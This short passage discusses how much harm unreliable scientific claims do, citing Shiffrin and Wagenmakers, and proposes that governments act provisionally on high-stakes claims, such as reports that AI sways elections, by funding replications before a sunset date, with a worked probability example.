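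Researchers disagree about how much harm unreliable claims do. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, Richard Shiffrin argues that unlikely results are mostly ignored, and that following up the important ones advances science. E.-J. Wagenmakers fears that false results could become so common that nobody can tell which findings are worth pursuing. Shiffrin makes an exception for reports with immediate consequences for society, which surely include reports that AI is swaying elections or causing psychosis.

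A government can act on such a claim provisionally by giving the measure an end date and paying for an independent replication before then. If the claim has a 54% probability of being true, a successful replication with 90% power would raise that to 95%, and a failed one would lower it to 11%. Either result should be enough to decide whether to keep most measures.
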